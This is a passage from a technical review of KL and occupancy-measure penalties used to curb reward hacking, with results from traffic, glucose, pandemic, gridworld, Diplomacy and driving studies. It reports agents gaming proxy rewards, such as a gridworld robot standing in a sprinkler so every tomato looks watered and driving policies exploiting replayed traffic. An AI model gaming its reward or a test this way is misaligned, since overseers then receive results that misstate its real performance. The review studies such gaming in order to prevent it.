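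A per-step average can also stay small when one decisive step changes a lot. Suppose a language model writes a 500-token solution, and training raises the probability of one final answer from 20% to 95% without changing the reasoning. If the answer is one token long, the divergence is 1.34 nats, or less than 0.003 nats per token. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that this weakens the KL penalty in a training method that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model can get the reward by settling on one answer, and it incurs the penalty on only a few tokens.

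### Compounding errors in continuous control

With discrete actions, the performance lost to imperfect imitation grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this loss can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out. The result applies to any learner that has only expert demonstrations and cannot interact with the environment, including one that uses offline reinforcement learning. It assumes that the learned policy is smooth and either deterministic or equally noisy in every state.

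The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using its data. Each system has its own expert, which would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would imitate neither expert. A policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the systems, where its small errors grow at every step.

KL offers little help here because it is infinite between any two deterministic policies that differ. A developer would have to judge closeness by the distance between the actions. The theorem implies that even a very small average distance in the recorded states can precede a large departure. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the errors of ordinary imitation compounded badly. A diffusion policy did better, and improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. They also prove that ordinary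 imitation avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

### Large differences with no effect on later states

In other tasks, actions do not affect the next state. Suppose a program recommends one of two drugs to each new patient at a clinic and never sees the patient again. A version that always recommends drug A has an infinite KL divergence from one that always recommends drug B, yet both are given the same patients. A divergence between their state distributions would therefore be zero, even though the choice of drug may matter a great deal to the patients. A divergence between their distributions of states and actions would be positive.

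Many differences between language-model agents are harmless in both respects. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) splits the KL divergence of an agent's output into a part that measures changes in the probabilities of the next states and a part that measures changes among outputs that lead to the same next state. Suppose an agent can announce in two ways that it will open a file, and training changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%. The divergence is 1.76 nats, about 125 times the robot's per-step figure, and all of it falls in the second part because both announcements lead to the same next state.

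### A bound based on occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures, the discounted distributions of the states and actions they visit. Their argument starts from how people choose proxy rewards. In ordinary traffic, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. This relation no longer holds if automated cars stop on a motorway's entry ramp, because traffic on the motorway then moves faster while the drivers stuck behind the stopped cars wait indefinitely.

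The definition of an r-correlated proxy captures this, because it requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward only on the states and actions the base policy visits. Elsewhere the proxy may be wrong by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition of an r-correlated proxy also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's data is 10% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9.

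The definition also yields the χ² lower bound on true gain from the previous section. If both rewards are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the proxy reward minus r times the true reward has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ², where χ² is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The proxy gain minus r times the true gain is therefore at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

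The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², so a proxy gain of 2 requires a χ² of at least 4. At r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 1 if χ² is 4, and the guarantee disappears once χ² exceeds 11.

A developer can turn the bound into a training objective by subtracting β√χ² from the proxy return, with β equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The penalty is therefore stronger when the correlation is weaker. The bound can show that a policy is no worse than the base policy, but it does not guarantee that training will find a better one. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a better policy exists but the bound is never positive.

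### Why a penalty on actions gives no such bound

They then prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give this assurance. The theorem covers every penalty that is an increasing function of KL, χ² or any other f-divergence (a family of measures built from probability ratios). For each such penalty there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

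The environment has four states. The proxy and the true reward agree in two of them, which the agent can never leave. In the other two, X and Y, the true reward is 1 and −1 respectively, and the proxy has the opposite sign. An agent in X can stay or move permanently to Y. The base policy makes this move with probability 1 − γ per step, and the learned policy makes it twice as often.

At γ = 0.99, these probabilities are 1% and 2%, and the KL divergence in X is 0.004 nats. At γ = 0.999, they are 0.1% and 0.2%, and the divergence is 0.0004 nats. In both cases the base policy spends equal time in X and Y, while the learned policy spends about twice as long in Y as in X. The penalty approaches zero as γ approaches 1, even though the harm remains. The occupancy bound does account for this harm. At r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, it allows for a loss of up to 0.12 standard deviations, and the actual loss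 is 0.08.

The result depends on measuring divergence as an average per step. At r = 0.5, the total discounted divergence over an episode is about 0.03 nats at either value of γ, so it does not vanish. In the proof, γ is also chosen after the penalty is fixed. A developer who knows the horizon could strengthen the penalty to suit it, and the theorem does not rule out that this would work in a given task. But a stronger penalty on actions also suppresses harmless or useful changes, and only experiments can show how large this drawback is.

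### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

A program can compute the KL divergence between two policies' action probabilities directly. It usually cannot compute an occupancy measure, because that depends on everything the environment might do. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two occupancies with a discriminator, a neural network that receives states and actions from both policies and learns to tell which policy each one came from. A perfectly trained discriminator gives the output

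d(s, a) = ln( μ_π(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) ),

where μ is the occupancy of a state and action together. If a certain low glucose level and dose make up 5% of the learned policy's data and 0.5% of the base policy's, the output is ln 10, or 2.3. The average of d over the learned policy's data estimates the KL divergence, and the average of e^d − 1 estimates χ².

Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) runs both policies in the environment, trains the discriminator on the results and lowers the reward wherever the learned policy goes unusually often. It then updates the policy with PPO and repeats the cycle. At each step, the KL version subtracts βd from the reward, while the χ² version subtracts an amount proportional to e^d. Value estimates carry these penalties back to earlier decisions, so an insulin controller is penalised for letting glucose drift even if every dose looked ordinary.

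Exponentiating the discriminator's output makes the χ² version unstable. Laidlaw and colleagues drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ², and they clip the penalty because training crashed without clipping. Clipping also caps the large ratios that χ² is meant to penalise, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. In the glucose environment, the discriminator's output agreed well with the exact ratio for states.

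### Results in five environments

They tested the penalties on five tasks, training five policies from different random seeds for every setting:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, the true reward was based on commute time, and the base policy imitated a standard model of human driving.
- In pandemic control, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost.
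- In glucose control, the agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured health risk, but the proxy put the cost of insulin first.
- In the language-model task, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.
- In a gridworld, a robot watered tomatoes but could also stand in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looked watered.

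The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
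| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | n/a | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than its base policy. In glucose control, an occupancy χ² penalty recovered 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, while an action KL penalty recovered none. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at each decision can stay close to the base policy's actions, but over many decisions the patient's glucose still moves far outside the healthy range.

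Action KL failed in this task at every strength tested. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 values of β spanning a factor of 20,000, and no median score exceeded the base policy's −72.6. Penalising the total KL instead of the per-step average would only rescale β, so the sweep also covers that alternative. Occupancy KL beat the base policy at three of the same 14 values. At the strongest penalty, it scored −118.5. A penalty that strong should have reproduced the base policy, so training must have introduced errors of its own.

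Action KL improved on the base policy in other tasks. In traffic control it achieved 70% of the possible gain, close to the result for the occupancy penalties. It also improved the language model and, modestly, the tomato robot. In pandemic control its gain of 0.06 was about the size of the variation between seeds. A χ² occupancy penalty on states alone scored −2.18 in traffic control, well below both action penalties, although penalties on states alone did best in pandemic control. In every case Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

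### Where the two penalties coincide

Most training of language models on human feedback treats the whole response as one action. The state is the user's prompt, which the model does not influence, so the occupancy divergence equals the average action divergence for KL, χ² and any other f-divergence. The table therefore has no occupancy figures for the language model.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for KL, the equality still holds if each token counts as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens can produce it. Different token choices therefore always lead to different states, and the occupancy KL equals the discounted total of the per-token KL. In other environments, the occupancy KL can be smaller than this total, because different actions may lead to the same state. It can never be larger, by the same whole-path reasoning that tightens the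 bound on state shift.

For an agent that uses tools, whether a KL penalty on actions equals one on state occupancy depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the complete transcript, the two are still equal, even when a website responds unpredictably, because the website's probabilities cancel out of the ratio. If the state is the condition of the files on a computer, many different transcripts can end in the same state, and an occupancy penalty on the files would ignore differences in wording. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to diverge once developers trained agents over long conversations or with tools. Yang and colleagues' phone agents gained modestly from a weak KL penalty, but it applied only to actions, so the result doesn't show which kind works better.

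### The costs of estimating occupancy

ORPO needs fresh data from the learned policy in every round. A hospital with only past records could not run it on patients and would need a simulator or a model of the environment fitted to the records. Any error in that model would also distort the estimated occupancy. An action penalty requires only the two policies' probabilities in recorded states.

Even with a simulator, the estimate can fail on states and actions that the reference policy never visits. The discriminator's output there should in theory be infinite, but Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that ORPO policies still visited them. They traced the problem to too few training updates for the discriminator. Increasing the number of updates greatly reduced these visits and improved the policies' worst-case reward.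 The discriminator flagged no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they note that it may simply have missed rare events. Their error bound for the estimated ratio shrinks as n^(−1/4) with n samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

Liu and colleagues also sharpened the bound by working out the worst true reward that is consistent with a correlation of r:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

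At r = 0.8, with a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 5, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 1.0, against 0.82 from the original. Both bounds become positive under the same condition, so the new one guarantees larger improvements but doesn't certify any policies that the original could not. Policies trained on the new objective had better worst-case rewards than ORPO policies and remained competitive on the true reward.

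### When no penalty strength works

Suppose a safe reference policy has a proxy return of 10, the best policy has 12 and a hacking policy has 20. The best policy diverges from the reference by 2 and the hacking policy by 4. With a penalty of β times the divergence, the best policy scores above the reference only if β is below 1, and above the hacking policy only if β is above 4. No value of β satisfies both conditions, even with perfect estimates of occupancy.

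Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four gridworlds. In each, they trained a safe reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy optimised for the true reward, using ten seeds. They then checked whether any β would rank the true-reward policy highest, using two occupancy penalties (KL and the square root of χ²) and two ways of turning value estimates into action probabilities. In nine of the 16 combinations of gridworld, penalty and conversion method, no β ranked it highest for any seed.

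In the tomato gridworld used by Opryshko and colleagues, a suitable β existed for 30% of seeds in one combination and for none in the other three, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had their clearest success with χ² on a similar task. One likely reason is that Laidlaw and colleagues made their reference policy by training on the true reward and adding 10% random actions, so a very good policy was close to it. The test by Opryshko and colleagues is also demanding, because it compares three finished policies without training any under the penalty. A policy between the reference and the best one might still have been an improvement.

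A poor reference policy limits the occupancy penalty in larger tasks too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties as a baseline in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. Their method collects preferences between episodes from the current policy and episodes from the reference policy, then uses them to learn a correction to the proxy reward. It outperformed the penalty, in part because the reference policies were not good enough for any of the penalties to succeed. The comparison favours the new method, which had extra information from simulated preferences based on the true reward. But it matched or outperformed the other methods even with a randomly initialised reference policy, because it uses the reference for comparison and does not require the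 learned policy to stay near it.

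## Does closeness to recorded human behaviour make an agent realistic and safe?

A penalty on occupancy can at most keep an agent near its reference policy. The third step in the argument that a small divergence leads to acceptable behaviour is the assumption that an agent near recorded human behaviour is also realistic and safe. Researchers have tested this assumption most directly with agents meant to act like people, in board games and simulated traffic.

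### Four kinds of similarity

People who call an agent "human-like" may mean any of four things:

- It predicts human actions, giving high probability to what a person did next in a recorded situation.
- It matches human trajectories, so that its speeds, distances and routes occur about as often as those in the records.
- It works well with people who share a road or a game with it.
- It avoids harm, causing few accidents and no severe ones.

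KL is tied most closely to prediction. If π_h is the policy of the people in the records, then

E_{a∼π_h}[−ln π(a|s)] = H(π_h) + KL(π_h‖π).

The left side is the cross-entropy, which is the agent's average prediction error. H(π_h) is the entropy of the human choices, a measure of their variety that does not depend on the agent. Lowering the forward KL from the real human policy therefore means predicting people better in the recorded situations. The other three kinds of similarity also depend on which situations the agent gets into and how others respond to it. A driving agent could predict a person's steering almost perfectly and still drift to the edge of its lane, where it has no recorded driving to copy.

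### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Programs that learn chess or Go through self-play reach superhuman strength, but people often find their moves hard to understand. Policies cloned from human games predict human moves better but play worse than strong humans. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined cloned chess and Go policies with a standard search method that looks ahead through possible moves. The search approximately maximises estimated value minus a KL penalty for departing from whatever policy it is given, here the clone.

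The table gives their results for chess players rated 1900 to 1999. The values of β are approximate, and draws count as half a win.

| β | Human moves predicted | Wins against the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 53.2% | n/a |
| 1.4 | 53.6% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 54.0% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 54.3% | 88% |
| 0.14 | 53.8% | 92% |
| 0.07 | 52.4% | 94% |

Weakening the penalty, down to a β of about 0.3, made the program stronger and better at predicting people. Strong players look ahead, and the clone, which has no search, copies this imperfectly. The gain in accuracy was larger for stronger players and tended to be larger in slower games, where people have more time to plan. Cross-entropy also fell, from 1.440 to 1.418 nats. The identity above implies that the search policy was 0.022 nats closer to the real players than their clone was, even though it had moved away from the clone.

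Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and usually need one another's help to win. In the "no-press" version, players move simultaneously and cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. On each turn, Jacob and colleagues sampled up to 30 likely actions for each player from the clone and used a value network to evaluate the resulting positions. They then repeatedly adjusted every player's policy in response to the others. Each adjustment moved a policy toward the closed form, in which an action's probability is proportional to its probability under the clone multiplied by exp(value/β).

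At β = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. At β = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. Two agents that had learned mainly by self-play predicted only 29% and 38% of human moves. The penalty therefore improved both prediction and strength over a wide range of β. The accompanying theorem explains little of this improvement, because it only guarantees that the final divergence from the clone is at most the largest possible reward divided by β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001.

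### Playing Diplomacy with people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added this kind of search to self-play training and replaced the single β with a range of values, because some people play closer to the clone than others. Their agent, Diplodocus, predicts human-like play from others using various values of β, but after the opening it chooses its own moves with β = 0.0001, which hardly restricts it to human-like play.

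Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. An average player would score about 14%. The two versions scored 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, scored 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the results do not prove that Diplodocus beats the best human players, but DORA's lower score is unlikely to be due to chance.

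A third agent, BRBot, scored 23% and ranked sixth. It had trained against players that imitated people, but had no penalty for departing from human play. Its result suggests that much of the advantage over DORA came from anticipating human play rather than imitating it.

Three expert players also reviewed anonymised games and judged human-likeness and cooperation separately. Two of them named the same version of Diplodocus as the most human-like and as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. The third picked one version as both the most human-like ("a boring human, but a human nonetheless") and the agent they would least like to work with. Three opinions are weak evidence, especially as the experts disagreed sharply about which version was stronger. But the third expert's answer makes sense, since an agent can play like a human and still be hard to work with.

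### How the Waymo benchmark scores realism

Driving researchers often measure realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark built on traffic recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, set out how it works. A simulator starts from one second of recorded traffic and runs the agents for the next eight seconds, 32 times over. The benchmark then compares the runs with what really happened, using statistics such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether a car left the road. For each statistic F, the 32 runs give an estimated probability p of the recorded outcome at each time step t. The score for one car is

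m = exp( (1/N) Σ_t ln p(F_t) ),

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities over N time steps. The benchmark averages these scores over cars and combines the statistics into one composite score, where higher is more realistic.

Improbable outcomes sharply lower a geometric mean. If the runs give the recorded speed a probability of 0.5 half the time and 0.02 the other half, the score is 0.1, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.26.

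The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent's runs cover what one driver did, which is not always the same as driving well. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park, while the simulated car continued safely along the road and scored low on its use of the map. In other scenes, sensor noise made recorded cars appear to collide, so agents that avoided the collision scored worse than agents that reproduced it. The second kind of similarity can thus conflict with the fourth.

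### A large driving model as the reference

In self-play traffic training, copies of one policy drive all the cars. If the reward covers only reaching a destination without crashing, it doesn't specify how fast to drive or which side of the road to use. The policy may therefore learn conventions that work among its copies but not with human drivers.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, penalised a self-play driving policy for its KL divergence from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. They tested one car at a time in unseen scenes where all the other cars replayed their recorded movements. The penalty reduced collisions from 27.3% to 14.7% of cases. The clone collided in 14.4% of cases but reached its destination in only 44%, compared with 76% for the regularised policy.

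SPACeR, the method of Chang and colleagues, uses a much stronger reference, a model with 3.2 million parameters trained on about 500,000 recorded scenes. The reference observes the whole scene, while the policy trained with it has about 65,000 parameters and observes only the agent's surroundings. Training adds α ln π_ref(a|s) to the reward for each action, so that likely human actions receive a higher reward, and subtracts β KL(π‖π_ref) from the objective.

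These two terms overlap, because the reverse KL can be written as

KL(π‖π_ref) = −E_{a∼π}[ln π_ref(a|s)] − H(π).

The KL penalty already rewards likely actions, and it also rewards variety through the entropy H(π). Suppose drivers at a junction go ahead 60% of the time and wait 40%. The likelihood reward alone is highest for a policy that always goes ahead, but the KL penalty is lowest for one that goes ahead 60% of the time.

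The experiments support this. With only task rewards, the realism score was 0.70. Adding the likelihood reward gave 0.69 and made the policy's actions less varied, while adding the KL penalty gave 0.73. With the KL penalty, Chang and colleagues could also remove the reward for reaching the destination, and the score was then 0.74 with or without the likelihood reward.

The main comparison includes two imitation models, SMART and CAT-K. CAT-K had extra training on its own simulated driving. The last column gives the average distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated run.

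| Method | Realism score | Distance from recorded path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | 0.710 | 12.7 |
| Self-play, KL to a simple clone | 0.716 | 12.3 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 |

SPACeR closed a little over half of the realism gap between unregularised self-play and CAT-K, its reference model. It also collided and left the road less often than either imitation model. When it instead used a small reference model that scored only 0.636, SPACeR still reached 0.732, so the task rewards must have supplied part of its realism.

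### Thirty minutes of driving and 20 billion steps

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, returned to a small clone but used far more self-play. They trained the clone on 200 nine-second recordings of expert drivers, then ran self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The penalty had a fixed β of 0.075 and applied in the states the learning policy visited.

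Their penalty is the forward KL, which mainly punishes a policy for omitting things that people do, whereas SPACeR uses the reverse KL. The direction probably does not explain much of the difference between the two driving studies, because Chang and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they tried the simple clone with both directions.

The regularised policy drove much more like a person. It took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the unregularised policy, which rushed to its destination. Regularisation reduced the average error along the recorded route from 13.3 to 5.6 metres and the sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. Both policies learned to reach their destinations, but divergence from the clone stayed low throughout training with the penalty and kept rising without it.

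The table shows the policies' results on 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed traffic. A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving toward it. The imitation model is SMART with the extra CAT-K training, and it learned from the full Waymo dataset, about 52 days of driving.

| Policy | Realism score | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
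| Self-play, no penalty | 0.680 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play, 30-minute clone | 0.725 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Imitation of 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The penalty cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and the remaining ones were milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by the change in the agent's velocity at impact. Serious injury becomes much more likely when this change exceeds 15 miles per hour, which happened in 23% of the unregularised policy's at-fault collisions and 2% of the regularised policy's. The number of at-fault collisions above this threshold fell from about 50 to about one.

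The regularised policy had fewer collisions but left the road more than twice as often as the policy trained without the penalty. It finished 96.8% of scenes without either failure, compared with 96.7% for the unregularised policy. Whether the penalty made driving safer therefore depends on how one weighs a severe crash against a wheel over the kerb. Most people would accept more wheels over the kerb in exchange for fewer severe crashes, but a developer who looked only at the overall success rate would see almost no benefit.

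Slower driving may account for much of the improvement in safety. Cornelisse and colleagues deliberately avoided adjusting the reward by hand, so they did not test whether a simple speed penalty would have improved safety as much. Still, the human data supplied a suitable pace without anyone having to specify it.

### More realistic but less safe

The imitation model had the highest realism score but also the most collisions overall, and more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the regularised policy. When it drove every car in the scene, it collided in 6.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the regularised policy. The two policies therefore rank in opposite orders on realism score and safety, as do SPACeR and its reference.

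A plausible reason is that recorded drivers seldom make serious mistakes, so an imitation model has few examples of recovery to learn from. It can match ordinary driving closely and still handle an unusual situation badly. A self-play policy starts by driving at random and receives a penalty for every crash, so it gets a lot of practice in dangerous situations. However, many driving styles avoid crashes, and the reward does not favour the human one. The KL penalty helps by pushing the policy toward the human style.

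The clone itself is the clearest evidence that a small divergence is not enough to make a policy safe. Its divergence from itself is zero, yet the 30-minute clone completed only 37% of the replayed scenes without a collision or leaving the road, against almost 97% for the policy that was merely close to it. The clone drove unsafely even though the recorded drivers were good, because small errors of imitation compound.

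More human data did not raise the regularised policy's realism score above 0.725. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the quality of the clone was the limiting factor. Their figures make this doubtful, because with 30 hours of data the clone's success rate rose from 37% to 67% while the realism of the resulting policy stayed the same. SPACeR's insensitivity to its reference policy is further evidence against this explanation. Perhaps even a poor clone conveys the most important habits, such as a normal speed, and the task reward determines most of the rest. The experiments used one fixed β, so they do not show whether a stronger penalty would have made better use of the better clones.

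The penalty also had a smaller effect than the variety of scenes used for self-play. On the 200 scenes with the most interaction between vehicles, an unregularised policy trained on ten scenes had at-fault collisions in 46% of runs. Regularising toward the 30-minute clone reduced this to 35%, whereas training on 50,000 scenes without the clone reduced it to 4.9%. Doing both reduced it to 2.6%. A developer cannot tell how many scenes a policy was trained on just from how close it is to human driving.

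Even at the best of these rates, 0.7% per nine-second scene, the regularised policy would cause a collision about every 20 minutes, far more often than people expect of a driver. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the recorded drivers' exact movements through the simulator, there were no collisions.

### Traffic that cannot react

The test itself may cause some of those collisions, because replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. If the agent drives more slowly than the original driver, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have braked. With a clone trained on only ten minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 1.4% while total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, as one would expect if replayed traffic were hitting slower cars. The at-fault rule excludes many such collisions, but it may also exclude collisions that the agent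 caused by pulling out in front of another car and being struck from the side.

An agent can also learn to exploit the test. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in that traffic, lower than those of any policy in the table above, but 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. They had learned to avoid cars on fixed paths, which is easier than dealing with drivers who respond.

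Cornelisse and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the 200 interactive scenes with simple reactive traffic. The other cars now follow the centre of their lanes and adjust their speed to keep a safe gap from the car ahead. The table gives at-fault collision rates, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

| Data for the clone | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
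| None (no penalty) | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The penalty still helped in reactive traffic, but less than in replayed traffic. With the 30-minute clone, the reduction was 2.3 percentage points in replayed traffic and 1.0 in reactive traffic. With the three-hour clone, the reduction in reactive traffic almost disappeared. For policies trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000, the 30-minute clone made no clear difference in reactive traffic (3.5% with the penalty, 3.2% without). Part of the improvement in replayed traffic may therefore come from matching the timing of cars that cannot adapt. An agent that drives at the original driver's pace reaches each junction when the replayed cars have left room for it.

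This kind of reactive traffic can't replace human drivers either, because the simulated drivers never wave anyone through, lose patience or misjudge a gap. Neither driving study tested an agent with human drivers, so their results are evidence about realism and simulated harm, but provide little evidence about how well an agent works with people. The Diplomacy tournament did test how well an agent works with people, but in a game where mistakes hurt nobody.

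Chang and colleagues had a related difficulty when they used SPACeR's cars as traffic for testing other driving programs. The programs' scores in replayed traffic correlated less with their scores in SPACeR's traffic than with their scores in CAT-K's traffic. Chang and colleagues interpret the lower correlation as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more realistically, but it could also mean that the cars behave wrongly in some new way. They would need to know how the same programs perform among real drivers to tell which explanation is right.

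## When the reference is only an estimate of the trusted policy

In the driving studies, the penalty kept each policy close to a model fitted to recordings of drivers. The fourth step in the argument from a small divergence to acceptable behaviour assumes that a policy close to this model is also close to the drivers themselves.

### Two small divergences and an infinite one

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to an estimate and still be far from each other. Suppose that clinicians in some state never give a certain dose, that a clone fitted to their records gives it 1% of the time, and that a controller copies the clone exactly. The controller's divergence from the clone is zero, and the forward KL from the clinicians to the clone is 0.010 nats. But the reverse KL from the controller to the clinicians is infinite, because the controller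 sometimes gives a dose that they never give. Cohen and colleagues use a two-outcome example of this kind to prove that, for any ε > 0, a learned policy and a trusted policy can both be within ε of an estimate while the KL between them is infinite.

If π_trust is the trusted policy and π_ref the estimate of it, then

KL(π‖π_trust) = KL(π‖π_ref) + E_{a∼π}[ ln( π_ref(a|s) / π_trust(a|s) ) ].

A developer can compute only the first term on the right. The other term measures how far the estimate overstates the probability of the learned policy's actions. Fitting the clone does little to keep this term small, because it minimises the forward KL, KL(π_trust‖π_ref). An action that the clinicians never take has zero weight in the forward KL, so the clone can overstate its probability while barely increasing the loss. Reinforcement learning then favours whichever of these actions earn a high reward.

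The measured divergence from the clone can mislead even when the divergence from the clinicians is finite. Suppose the clinicians give a dose one time in a million, the clone gives it one time in a thousand, and the controller raises it to 5%. The controller is 0.15 nats from the clone but 0.49 nats from the clinicians. The clone's error, measured in the direction that fitting minimises, is 0.001 nats. A developer would need about 3,000 records of that state, none of them showing the dose, to be 95% confident that the clinicians' true rate is below one in a thousand.

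Theoretical guarantees for cloning have the same limit. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) bounds the KL divergence from the expert to the clone, but only by assuming a minimum probability.

KL divergence between Gaussian policies satisfies a relaxed triangle inequality. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the KL divergence from one Gaussian to a second is at most a small ε, and from the second to a third is also at most ε, then the divergence from the first to the third is at most about 4ε. For Gaussians of equal width, the factor of four arises because KL is proportional to the squared distance between the means, and two equal shifts in the same direction double that distance. The factor grows for larger divergences. Two steps of 0.1 nats can add up to 0.50 nats, and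 two steps of 1 nat can add up to 8.1 nats. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) had proved a bound about twice as large for small ε.

If the clinicians, the clone and the controller all draw doses from normal distributions, a controller close to an accurate clone is also close to the clinicians. This requires the clone to be accurate in the state where the controller acts, but developers can check its accuracy only in states for which they have records.

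### Clones that are too certain away from the data

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) examines what a clone of an expert predicts in states outside the demonstrations. In the paper's setting, a robot first receives a few expert demonstrations and then learns by trial and error, with a reverse KL penalty for departing from the clone. The clone is a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over actions for each state.

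Rudner and colleagues found that the predicted variance was fairly small along the expert's path and collapsed to nearly zero elsewhere, where it kept shrinking as the fitting continued. A good estimate would instead become less certain as the robot moved away from the demonstrations. Maximum likelihood fits the network only to the recorded states, so nothing in the objective makes its predictions uncertain in other states.

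The KL between two Gaussians shows why this matters. For a learned policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a clone with μ₀ and σ₀, it is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the means differ by 0.3. If σ₀ is also 0.1, the divergence is 4.5 nats. If σ₀ collapses to 0.01, the divergence rises to about 497 nats. The gradient that pulls an action back toward the clone's mean grows as 1/σ₀², so it becomes a hundred times as strong. The penalty is therefore strongest where the clone has no data and its mean is little more than a guess.

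To isolate the effect of the reference policy's variance, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose mean actions earned 60% of the best possible return and gave it a constant variance of 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL term and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

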